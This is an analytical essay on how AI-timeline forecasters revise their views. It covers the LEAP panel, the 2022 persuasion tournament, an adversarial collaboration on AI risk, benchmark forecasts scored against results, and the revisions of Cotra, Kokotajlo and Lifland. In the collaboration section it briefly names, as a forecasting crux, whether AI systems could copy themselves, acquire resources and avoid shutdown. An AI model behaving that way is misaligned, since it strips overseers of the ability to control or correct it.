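A panellist could move her AGI date from 2070 to 2050 without changing her answer about 2040, because both dates fall after it. She could also come to expect that AI will matter as much as electricity by 2040 without expecting AGI any sooner, if she thinks businesses will make good use of systems well short of AGI. The scale measures effects on society, which depend on how fast institutions change. One expert on the panel argued that even unexpectedly fast progress in AI would take a long time to improve many fields, because of barriers that only people working in those fields can see.

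LEAP first asked for an AGI date in spring 2026, so the experts' median of 2050 can't be compared with an earlier answer. Superforecasters gave a median of 2047. Both medians are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, and both groups put the chance of that at 80%.

The panel's demanding definition helps explain such late dates. AI must outdo a 90th-percentile professional in *every* primarily non-physical occupation, so it wouldn't qualify if it beat nearly all lawyers, programmers and accountants but was only as good as an average psychotherapist. The institute also describes the milestone in a footnote as AI outperforming "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". This version compares AI with better humans but seems to allow it to fall short in a few occupations, so panellists who relied on different wordings may have forecast different events.

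The question also asks when more than half of the panel will *agree* that AGI exists. A panellist who expects AGI in 2040, but thinks her colleagues will take four years to agree that it exists, should answer 2044. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises the reporting of an earlier question on similar grounds. The organisers had written that experts saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the survey had asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. Someone certain that progress will be moderate, but that 23% of her colleagues will call it rapid, would answer 23%. The AGI question avoids that confusion because it asks for a probability and a date, but the answers still combine beliefs about AI with beliefs about the panel.

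In the same wave, the median expert expected AI to reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2030 and AGI by 2050. For superforecasters, the dates were 2028 and 2047. The panel therefore expected that a model that can reliably do a day's programming would still have most of the way to go to reach AGI. A panellist who believes this could see AI reach the eight-hour mark two years early and reasonably move her AGI date by much less than two years.

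The next two waves, in May–June and June–July 2026, covered the risks and benefits of AI, and their published highlights concern new questions. The organisers plan to repeat many more of the earlier questions, including whether AI will help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems. That question should be a better test of whether panellists change their minds, because evidence since 2025 bears directly on it.

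### The 2022 persuasion tournament

LEAP's organisers kept panellists apart because of what happened when they brought forecasters together for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and climate. It asked about near-term events and the chance of human extinction by 2100.

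Participants first forecast alone. They then exchanged arguments in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and revised their numbers. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that experts and superforecasters had to argue with each other. Finally, each team read another team's written case before its members gave their last forecasts.

The organisers paid for accuracy on questions that would be answered within a few years. They couldn't do this for distant questions, such as those about 2100, so they rewarded participants for predicting what other forecasters would say. This is an odd substitute for predicting the world, but it gives each side a reason to learn how the other thinks. The organisers also offered rewards for persuasive explanations.

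After four months, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Karger and colleagues thought this lack of convergence made more sense if participants were looking to confirm what they already believed, on questions whose answers could not embarrass them for decades. They thought it would be puzzling if participants were Bayesians patiently sifting evidence. As support, they reported that the participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

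There are less damning explanations. Some participants later recalled that the tournament demanded so much effort that they took less part in the discussions than they had intended, so they may have missed arguments that would have persuaded them. Neither side could point to a record that settled the matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so, but those results came later. Murphy and colleagues also report that accuracy on the short-range questions had no correlation with beliefs about the long run.

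### The adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In 2023 some of the same researchers tried again with fewer people and much more discussion. They ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and to agree on evidence that might settle the matter. They recruited 22 participants, half concerned about AI and half sceptical. The concerned participants were all specialists, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters. Each person spent between 25 and 100 hours on the project over eight weeks, so lack of effort is a poor explanation for the results.

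At the end of the study, the concerned group's median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group had moved substantially towards the other. This is not very surprising, because the organisers had chosen people who disagreed strongly, and anyone easily talked out of their view would probably have abandoned it before the study began. The study provides little evidence about how people with views between the two groups' would respond.

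The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their minds, among events that could happen by 2030. One of the best was whether an organisation such as METR would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The organisers calculated that learning the answer to a top question would, on average, narrow the gap of roughly twenty percentage points by only about one. Different expectations about the next few years therefore explained very little of the dispute.

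The groups agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% probability to a wider set of bad outcomes within the next thousand years, including a collapse in population or very low well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. They still disagreed, mostly about how soon such things could happen and how much evidence an extraordinary claim needs to justify a high probability. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought past experience was a poor guide if humanity faced a more intelligent rival.

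The size of the gap between the two groups is also a misleading measure of whether they respond to evidence. The concerned group's 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and the sceptics' 0.12% is odds of about 1 to 830, so evidence would need a likelihood ratio of about 200 to bring a sceptic up to the concerned group's figure. Suppose both groups accept a finding that is ten times more likely if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. The sceptics should rise from 0.12% to 1.2% and the concerned group from 20% to 71%. Both groups have updated correctly and agree about what the evidence means, but the gap between them has grown from about 20 percentage points to 70. Reassuring evidence of the same strength would instead take them to 0.012% and 2.4%, and an observer might conclude that the two sides had converged.

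### When an "if" comes true

A better way to test someone's willingness to change her mind is to ask her in advance what a particular event would imply, then wait for it to happen. The Forecasting Research Institute came close to this in its 2025 study of biological risk. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert said 0.3%.

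The researchers then asked how that figure would change if AI reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving practical problems in virus laboratories. If that happened, the median expert would raise their estimate of the yearly risk to 1.5%. Over ten years, this increases the estimated chance of such an epidemic from 3% to 14%.

Most of the experts didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. Later testing with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio indicated that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, a few months after the experts had answered and before the institute published the study in July. An expert who had estimated 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could do this, and hadn't expected it before 2030 would therefore have had to raise her estimate fivefold within months to be consistent with her own answers.

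She might have good reasons not to revise her estimate. When she imagined the ability arriving in the 2030s, she may have pictured other advances arriving with it, such as cheaper laboratory equipment. She may also decide that a test AI passed so early can't be measuring what makes virologists dangerous. And governments and companies could act to lower the risk. The same experts thought that combining safeguards on AI models with screening of synthetic DNA orders would bring it back down to about 0.4%.

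But Tetlock heard similar replies from political experts whose predictions had failed. The objection that the test is too easy is much more convincing from someone who raised it before AI passed. The study shows how large a revision the experts said they would make, and that they were badly wrong about when they would have to make it. To learn whether they made the revision, someone would have to ask the same people again.

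### Stubbornness, or evidence that hardly matters?

A rise of 0.20 on a ten-level scale looks small for nine months in which AI improved quickly. One possible explanation is stubbornness. The panellists had public records, professional identities and, in many cases, years of argument behind them, and similar people had debated for months in 2022 without changing their minds. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. We would expect less disagreement if evidence alone determined their forecasts.

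Panellists may also leave a forecast unchanged because the news had little to do with the question. LEAP's conditional forecasts show how much the expected effect of AI progress varies by question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median forecasts for average global life satisfaction in 2040 are mostly around 5.5 or 5.6 out of 10, whether AI progress is slow or rapid. A panellist who holds that view could become certain of rapid progress and reasonably leave her forecast unchanged.

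An expert's forecasts of AI catastrophe can be checked for consistency even if nobody knows the true risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gives a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. For simplicity, suppose progress can only be slow or rapid. An expert with these estimates who raises her probability of rapid progress from 25% to 50% should then raise her estimate of catastrophe from 4% to 6%. If she leaves it at 4%, her answers contradict each other.

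The same method would show whether 0.20 was too small. Suppose a panellist's expected level for 2040 is 7.6 if progress is slow and 8.8 if it is rapid. A rise of 0.20 then means she has become about 17 percentage points more confident of rapid progress, a modest response to an eventful year. If her two levels are instead 7.8 and 8.2, the same rise means she has become 50 points more confident, which may be an overreaction. Without panellists' conditional answers to the 2040 question, the shift could be either.

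The LEAP result is only weak evidence that forecasters are stubborn. Nine months is a short time, the question concerns society fourteen years ahead, and both expert groups moved in the expected direction. The tournament and the adversarial collaboration look worse for the forecasters, but they mainly tested whether arguments change minds, and many participants had presumably already met the main arguments about AI risk. A Bayesian shouldn't update again on a familiar argument just because someone repeats it well. A stronger complaint is that so few near-term events would have changed these forecasters' views that they could be wrong for a long time without seeing a reason to revise.

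Repeating the conditional questions along with the main ones would distinguish between these explanations, but it would demand a lot of time from busy people, which isn't a problem with AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) has a group of models forecast catastrophic risks every week, including how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. The models have their own biases, and their forecasts may partly reflect what human experts have published. But if the models' forecasts moved sharply after some result and the panel's didn't, the organisers would know which question to put to the panel next.

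## Short-range forecasts scored against results

We can't score a forecast for 2040 until 2040, but the organisers of panels and tournaments also ask about the next year or two, and many of those questions now have answers. Comparing the forecasts with the answers shows how far off people were and in which direction. When the same people forecast again, we can also see whether they corrected their mistakes.

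Most of these questions concern benchmarks, fixed sets of test problems that researchers use to compare AI models. Benchmark scores are precise and public, so they leave less room for the excuses Tetlock heard from political experts.

### Early tests, 2021 and 2022

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Its forecasters predicted the best score any AI would reach on each of four benchmarks in June of each of the next four years. The benchmarks included MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level.

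The forecasters expected AI to score 12.7% on MATH by June 2022 and just over 50% by 2025, which Steinhardt thought surprisingly high. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that AI reached 50.3% on MATH in the first year and about 68% on MMLU, where the forecast was 57.1%. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' ranges. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 to predict the 2026 MATH score, and they had given only about a 25% chance that it would be higher than 50.3%.

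The error on MATH was so large because Google happened to publish its result on the day the question closed. If Google had published a day later, the record at closing would still have been about 7%, and the forecast would have been slightly too optimistic. On another of the four benchmarks, which tests whether models can recognise images altered to fool them, progress was slower than the forecasters expected.

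The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked similar questions with later deadlines. The Forecasting Research Institute has since published the probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
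| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If we multiply the probabilities in each column, the four results together are about 65 times more likely under the experts' forecasts than under the superforecasters'. That would be strong evidence for the experts' view of AI if the results were independent, but better language models contributed to all four, so the real figure is much smaller.

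The experts did worse on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, the experts by a larger margin. Experts generally expected faster technological change than superforecasters did on these questions, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Over all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

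### Starting from today's costs

Answers to the tournament's questions about training costs show what some forecasters used as a starting point. In *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, Hadshar reports median forecasts for the cost of the most expensive training run by the end of 2024. The superforecasters' median was $35 million and the experts' was $60 million. Epoch AI later estimated that the largest run of 2023 cost about $60 million, so a run had already exceeded the superforecasters' median a year before the deadline.

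One team said its lower estimates "anchor on present project costs with a modest multiplier", while its higher ones followed Cotra in expecting rapid growth. Another team noted that training costs seemed to have stayed at around $10 million for several years. Here the published anchor, Cotra's report, moved estimates in the right direction, while anchoring on present costs kept them too low.

Errors like this can move an AGI forecast by decades. Hadshar put the tournament's forecasts for spending and algorithmic progress into an Epoch AI model whose default median for transformative AI was 2036. The superforecasters' inputs moved the median to 2065, and the experts' to 2052. Growth in spending made the biggest difference, closely followed by algorithmic progress. Superforecasters expected spending to grow by 6–11% a year, while Epoch AI's range was 34–91%.

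An outdated starting figure also affected a 2025 survey by the AI Digest, an online publication. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the survey's 421 respondents as mostly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030. They predicted several benchmark results well. For FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low for a cybersecurity test (62%, against a result of 82%) and too high for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems (88%, against 80.9%).

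But respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey form gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on an old number for OpenAI, when the correct figure was about $6.4 billion. If the median respondent had applied the same growth to the correct figure, the forecast would have been about $22 billion. On that assumption, the outdated number accounts for about two-fifths of the error, and the rest came from underestimating growth. Respondents could also give 80% confidence intervals, which contained the true SWE-bench score 87% of the time but the true revenue only 58% of the time.

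### The panel and Todd's scorecard

The LEAP panellists underestimated progress by more. In October 2026 Todd compared their forecasts and his own with the results so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the panel's median forecasts for FrontierMath. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the experts' forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems.

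| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Experts: 55% by 2027, 75% by 2030. Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Experts: 14% in 2026, 33% by end of 2030. Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts: 3.4 hours. Superforecasters: 3.5 hours. Public: 3 hours. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
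| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. When it opened, the longest measured 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, while panellists were still answering, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. That was slightly above the public's forecast and slightly below the experts', with more than seven months of the year left.

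Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and that experts did better but still underestimated it. He predicted faster progress than most in his own forecasts, which he calls rushed. Even so, the true figure fell outside his range on two of five questions, and both times he had expected far less progress.

A scorecard from October 2026 probably overstates how much forecasters underestimated AI progress. AI can pass a year-end forecast as early as April, but nobody can show that a forecast was too high until the year ends. Todd, for example, thinks his median forecast of $225 billion for frontier AI revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out too high. The timing of the scorecard doesn't explain the misses on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench, where AI passed the experts' figures for 2030 at least four years early.

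### The mathematics forecasts

The largest errors were in mathematics. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow. By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

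The LEAP panel came closer with its forecasts from August and September 2025, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). The median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving a Millennium problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. This implies a 50% chance by about 2037, some 17 years earlier than the median in the AI Impacts survey, which was less than a year older, though the respondents and wording were different. The median of 17 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035.

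Some of this caution concerned procedure. The Millennium Prize rules require at least two years between a solution's publication and an award, and several panellists argued that this nearly ruled out 2027 and perhaps 2030, whatever AI could do. Todd notes that formally validating the Navier–Stokes solution could take several years. The Metaculus question required AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. A panellist who gave a 10% chance by 2027 may therefore have thought a correct proof by then was much more likely.

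Many panellists also doubted that AI could do the mathematics. One mathematician pointed out that gifted students can solve Olympiad problems in an afternoon using known techniques, whereas someone can spend an entire career on a Millennium problem without solving it. Others noted that people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. Todd, who gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027, had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights.

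The distinction was reasonable, but AI got from one to the other in little more than a year. AI models performed at gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad, but all failed the hardest problem. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that several AI systems got perfect scores at the Olympiad in July 2026. The Navier–Stokes solution followed two months later.

Panellists also disagreed about whom to believe. Those who gave high probabilities often cited a January 2025 statement by DeepMind's Hassabis that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem, later identified as Navier–Stokes, and would need a year to a year and a half. One sceptic cited the president of the Clay Institute, which awards the prizes, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about these problems. Taking Hassabis at his word would have produced a better forecast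 than discounting his statement because he had a product to sell. He was right about the problem and his estimate was only a couple of months early, although OpenAI, not DeepMind, found the solution.

### Forecasts that were too fast

Hassabis's slight optimism was typical of company leaders, who Todd finds were the main group to expect too much, though only by a little. Someone who heard a leader promise something in six months, and expected it in six to eighteen months, would have been fairly accurate. This record doesn't strongly show that leaders read the evidence better than others, because someone who always expects fast progress will look good in a fast period, and company leaders have commercial reasons to expect it.

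*AI 2027* allows a more exact comparison because it contains many dated predictions. Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published this scenario in April 2025. In it, AI takes over coding at the start of 2027 and reaches superintelligence, far beyond human ability, by the end of that year. The group later compared the pace of real events with the scenario. If an event predicted for ten months after publication takes twenty months, the pace is 50%.

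Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that overall progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as AI 2027 had predicted. By July 2026 more data had raised their preliminary estimate to about 75%, and Todd cites a range of 70–90%. At 65%, full automation of coding would come in late 2027 and superintelligence in mid-2029; at 75%, they would come in about August 2027 and late 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected somewhat later dates than this simple scaling gives, because they thought computing power and the number of researchers would grow more slowly.

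The 65% figure comes from grouping similar predictions before averaging. Averaging all the individual predictions instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The individual results vary widely. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. It predicted that OpenAI would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, which happened by October. OpenAI's 2025 revenue, however, slightly exceeded the $18 billion in the scenario. The time horizon grew at 104% of the pace in a central run of the underlying model, but at only 66% of the pace in the originally published graph, which contained an error.

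The scenario also described something close to its authors' modal outcome, which was earlier than their median, so they should have expected events to run somewhat behind it. A pace of 65–90% is therefore a smaller error than it looks, and Todd ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts he examined.

### Jobs, growth and public concern

Most forecasters, Todd included, correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. This is weaker evidence of their skill than the benchmark results, because a rule that predicts no change would also have been right. It is also weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, since someone who expects AGI in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2060 could both have predicted normal employment in 2026.

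It does count against the expectation that high benchmark scores would quickly disrupt the economy. Respondents to the 2025 survey made a related mistake about public opinion, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem when only about 0.6% did.

Forecasters in a Metaculus tournament underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated other indicators, including, to a lesser extent, economic ones, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy in 2023. Since then, however, even people with very short timelines have underestimated AI revenue. Todd reports that most forecasters also underestimated AI's use at work, expecting people to use it for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, when the actual figure was 5.7%. AI companies can evidently sell a great deal before AI has much effect on national statistics.

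### Did the next forecasts err less?

The fairest test of whether forecasters learn is how they predict after a mistake. In July 2022, soon after AI had far exceeded the MATH forecasts, Steinhardt published his own predictions for June 2023. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his range and the MMLU result at the 66th. Metaculus users did slightly better. Steinhardt had thought the original MATH forecast for 2025 too high, so his new predictions were a good correction, though two results are too few to establish skill.

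Hypermind's forecasters corrected their error on MATH, where the second result fell within their range, but the MMLU result was again far outside it. They had also missed public evidence that their MMLU forecast was too low. Their median for June 2023 was 72.5%, but Steinhardt calculated that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give about 74%. One participant suspected that some forecasts were left over from the previous year, and that showing the current score on the forecasting page led less informed people to make lower forecasts.

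The tournament's superforecasters also revised their forecasts too little. They were initially 95% sure that the MATH score in 2024 would be no higher than 55%. They raised their forecasts after Google's result, and one participant cited Steinhardt's first contest as a warning against underestimating progress. But by August 2023, Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the 2024 score would exceed even their revised upper limit.

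Forecasters can also overcorrect. While the 2025 survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast from before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result. The median afterwards was closer, but about 10% too high.

Todd's early forecasts were too slow mainly because he split the difference between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance each to the old trend, in which time horizons double every seven months, and the new one, in which they double every four. A one-hour horizon would grow in a year to 3.3 hours on the old trend and 8 hours on the new one. If she forecasts the midpoint, counted in doublings, she gets 5.1 hours. That will be too low if the new trend continues, even though she hasn't reasoned badly.

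Her next forecast will show whether she has learned. Suppose growth in a single year typically misses its trend by about one doubling. A result of 8 hours is then 2.3 times as likely on the new trend as on the old one, so she should raise the new trend's probability from 50% to 70%. For the following year, she should forecast about 49 hours. If she gives the two trends equal weight again, she will forecast 41 hours. If the new trend continues, the result will be 64 hours. A forecaster who learns correctly can be too low two years in a row, but her second error should be smaller than her first.

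Todd says that his forecasts improved after 2025, and his time-horizon forecast fits that account. Going from 1.5 hours in late April to his 6 hours by December requires a doubling about every four months. The experts' 3.4 hours requires one about every seven months, almost exactly the long-run trend Kwa and colleagues had published a year earlier. The median panellist in spring 2026 forecast as if progress would return to that older rate. This is consistent with the seven-month figure having become an anchor, but some panellists may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, and the median may have matched the trend by chance.

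This doesn't mean that forecasters should always predict faster progress. Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave dates for 32 milestones, and Asterisk, checking the dates after ChatGPT's release, judged them "just right" overall. Metaculus found that its AI forecasts as a whole clearly beat naive baselines. A forecaster who had corrected for underestimation in 2021 would have done better on MATH but worse on altered images.

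### What benchmark errors imply for AGI dates

Suppose that in mid-2025 a forecaster expected AI to reach 94% on FrontierMath in five years and AGI to arrive in twenty, in 2045. AI reached 94% in just over a year, but that result alone doesn't determine whether, or how far, she should move her AGI date. If she decides the test was easier than she thought, she can keep 2045. If she thinks AI has gained four years but will now progress at the rate she expected, her date becomes 2041. If she concludes that everything is happening about five times as fast as she expected, the twenty years shrink to four, and she should say 2029.

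AI's new proofs make it hard to argue that the mathematics tests were too easy, and fast-growing revenue suggests that the improvement isn't confined to tests. Normal employment and GDP figures count against the view that everything is moving five times as fast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that most evidence of better reasoning comes from mathematics and programming, and that experts disagree about whether the gains will carry over to other fields. Someone whose AGI forecast depends on progress in fields such as law or management has therefore learned less from FrontierMath than someone who expects AI to reach AGI by automating AI research.

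Accurate benchmark forecasts also don't show whose AGI dates to trust. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that the 2025 respondents had a median of 2030 for human-level AI and were about right on benchmarks, but calls it naive to draw a conclusion about timelines from that. In Epoch AI's comparison, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 made more aggressive benchmark forecasts than the rest but were no more accurate. Those with later dates scored slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.39). Someone can also expect rapid progress on benchmarks but put AGI decades away because they think benchmarks measure little of what human workers do.

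The same limit applies to the superforecasters' poor results on AI in the 2022 tournament. Those results are a good reason to distrust their forecasts of benchmark scores, but a weaker reason to distrust their AGI dates. They gave only a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while the experts gave 9%.

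## Public revisions by individual forecasters, 2020 to August 2026

Panels show how far groups of forecasters revise their estimates, but seldom why. A few individual forecasters have published both their dates and their reasons for changing them, in some cases several times. Those reasons help us distinguish revisions based on new information about AI from revisions based on changes in the forecasters' own reasoning.

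### Cotra's first revision

By August 2022, two years after finishing her report, Cotra had moved her median for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%. The second change moved the odds from 15:85 to 35:65, so everything she had learned and reconsidered in two years had the same effect as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about three.

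She listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, and none of the top four was new evidence. In 2020 she had pictured a transformative model as one that could do almost everything a remote worker can, particularly scientific research. She now thought a model that could automate most AI research would be enough, because it would quickly help build the rest. For example, if the field would otherwise need ten years to get from a given point to an AI scientist, automation that made it ten times as fast would reduce that to one year.

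She had also expected that a transformative model would have to learn unfamiliar skills quickly, and that teaching it to do so would require very long training tasks. She had seen little evidence that such training had become cheaper, but she decided that a system could probably meet the lower bar of automating AI research without it. She also gave more weight to the possibility that a language model scaled up to about the size of a brain would be enough. Finally, she wanted her forecast to have spending and research grow faster once AI made money, instead of following fixed trends.

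New evidence came lower on her list. AI had kept improving with scale, but this changed her estimate only a little because her report had already given an 80% chance that scaling would work. Progress on some benchmarks had been faster than forecasters expected, which she counted as a reason for earlier dates, though she didn't know how much weight to give it. She also corrected a mistake about the price of computation in 2020, which was almost ten times lower than she had assumed. In principle, she could have known this at the time.

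Most of the ten-year shift therefore seems to have come from her rethinking what transformative AI requires. Faster AI progress than she expected was a smaller part of her case, though someone who saw only the two dates might have taken it for the main reason. She credited several of the arguments to conversations with Christiano, Kokotajlo and the researcher Carl Shulman.

One result moved Cotra toward later dates. Research on a DeepMind model called Chinchilla had shown that training a smaller model on more data produces a better model for the same amount of computation. Her method based the size of the model on the brain, and the result implied that a model of that size needed more data than she had thought. A commenter found it strange that a more efficient way to improve AI could be a reason to expect later dates. But the result should move forecasters toward earlier dates if they start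 from a level of performance, and toward later dates if, like Cotra, they start from a fixed model size.

The ten-year figure also depends on how slowly her probabilities rose after 2040. She gave transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 60% chance by 2050. If both probabilities had been five percentage points lower, her median would have been about 2045.

Cotra named pressures that might have biased her in either direction. A large revision would make her earlier view look less reasonable, so she had an incentive to revise slowly. But most of her friends and colleagues expected AI soon, and for two years she had constantly heard that her dates were too late and almost never that they were too early. She didn't know how to correct for either pressure.

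She has since moved further. In a later exchange she gave a 25% chance by 2028 and a median of 2031 or 2032, though for a milestone well short of transformative AI. In her 2020 model, the chance of transformative AI by 2028 was about 5%. If the milestones were the same, her estimate would have risen fivefold, and a forecaster should expect a rise that large with at most 20% probability.

### A year-end forecast overtaken by February

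In January 2026 Cotra forecast that the longest 50% time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours. She put her 20th percentile at 15 hours and her 80th at about 40. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon at the time, at 4 hours 49 minutes.

Cotra, who by then worked at METR, explained her 24-hour estimate on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026). From 2019 to 2025, time horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year. Two doublings from 4 hours 49 minutes give about 19 hours. She thought the trend might have sped up recently but wasn't sure, so she raised her estimate to 24 hours. If she had assumed the faster rate, a doubling every four months, her estimate would have been about 39 hours, which is almost exactly her 80th percentile. Measured in doublings, her estimate was about a third of the way from the old trend to the faster one.

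Her record gave her no obvious reason to go further. When she scored her 2025 forecasts, she had been too optimistic on almost every benchmark, with FrontierMath the main exception. She had also badly underestimated AI revenue, and her best guess was that the survey form had given too low a starting figure. A forecaster who tried to learn from those scores would have mistakenly aimed lower on benchmarks in 2026.

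In February METR estimated the horizon of the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end would make the new model hardly better than the old one, while the high end would already be almost three times her year-end forecast. By March she expected a horizon of over 100 hours by December, far above her 80th percentile from January.

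The measurement alone couldn't justify such a large change, and she didn't take it literally. She also looked at the underlying tasks. METR's set had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. Outside METR's tests, AI agents had done some precisely specified jobs, such as writing a web browser, that would take a person weeks or months.

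Cotra also had a theoretical reason to expect faster growth. Several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, because each step depends on the last, but they can split a month-long project fairly well and can nearly always split a year-long one. If long projects are collections of shorter ones, an AI that can consistently do 80-hour tasks might manage much longer projects by handing out the pieces. She doubted this would work completely, since deciding how to divide a six-month project might itself take two months, but the possibility made it hard to justify a ceiling on the year-end figure.

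Her forecast for a more distant milestone barely moved. In January she gave a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2026, meaning that the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and slow by less than a quarter. Other forecasters told her that seemed a bit high. After Opus 4.6, she thought 10% was about right again. She still thought AI systems lacked researchers' judgement and creativity, and a software test gives little evidence about either.

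We may never be able to check her 100-hour forecast, because METR's measurements became unreliable above 16 hours. But her account of the January forecast is useful because she identified the number that made it too low. She had started from a long-run trend, which was sensible, and adjusted in the right direction, but not far enough.

### Kokotajlo and Lifland before *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project has published the longest record of individual revisions. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) traces Kokotajlo's median dates for AGI since 2018 and Lifland's since 2021. Both now define AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The table adds their April 2026 revision.

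| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's AGI median | Lifland's AGI median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024–January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
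| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The early entries are rough. Kokotajlo's 2070 and 2050 dates are guesses based on the probabilities he gave for 2040, and his 2030 date was for a "point of no return", which could come before AGI.

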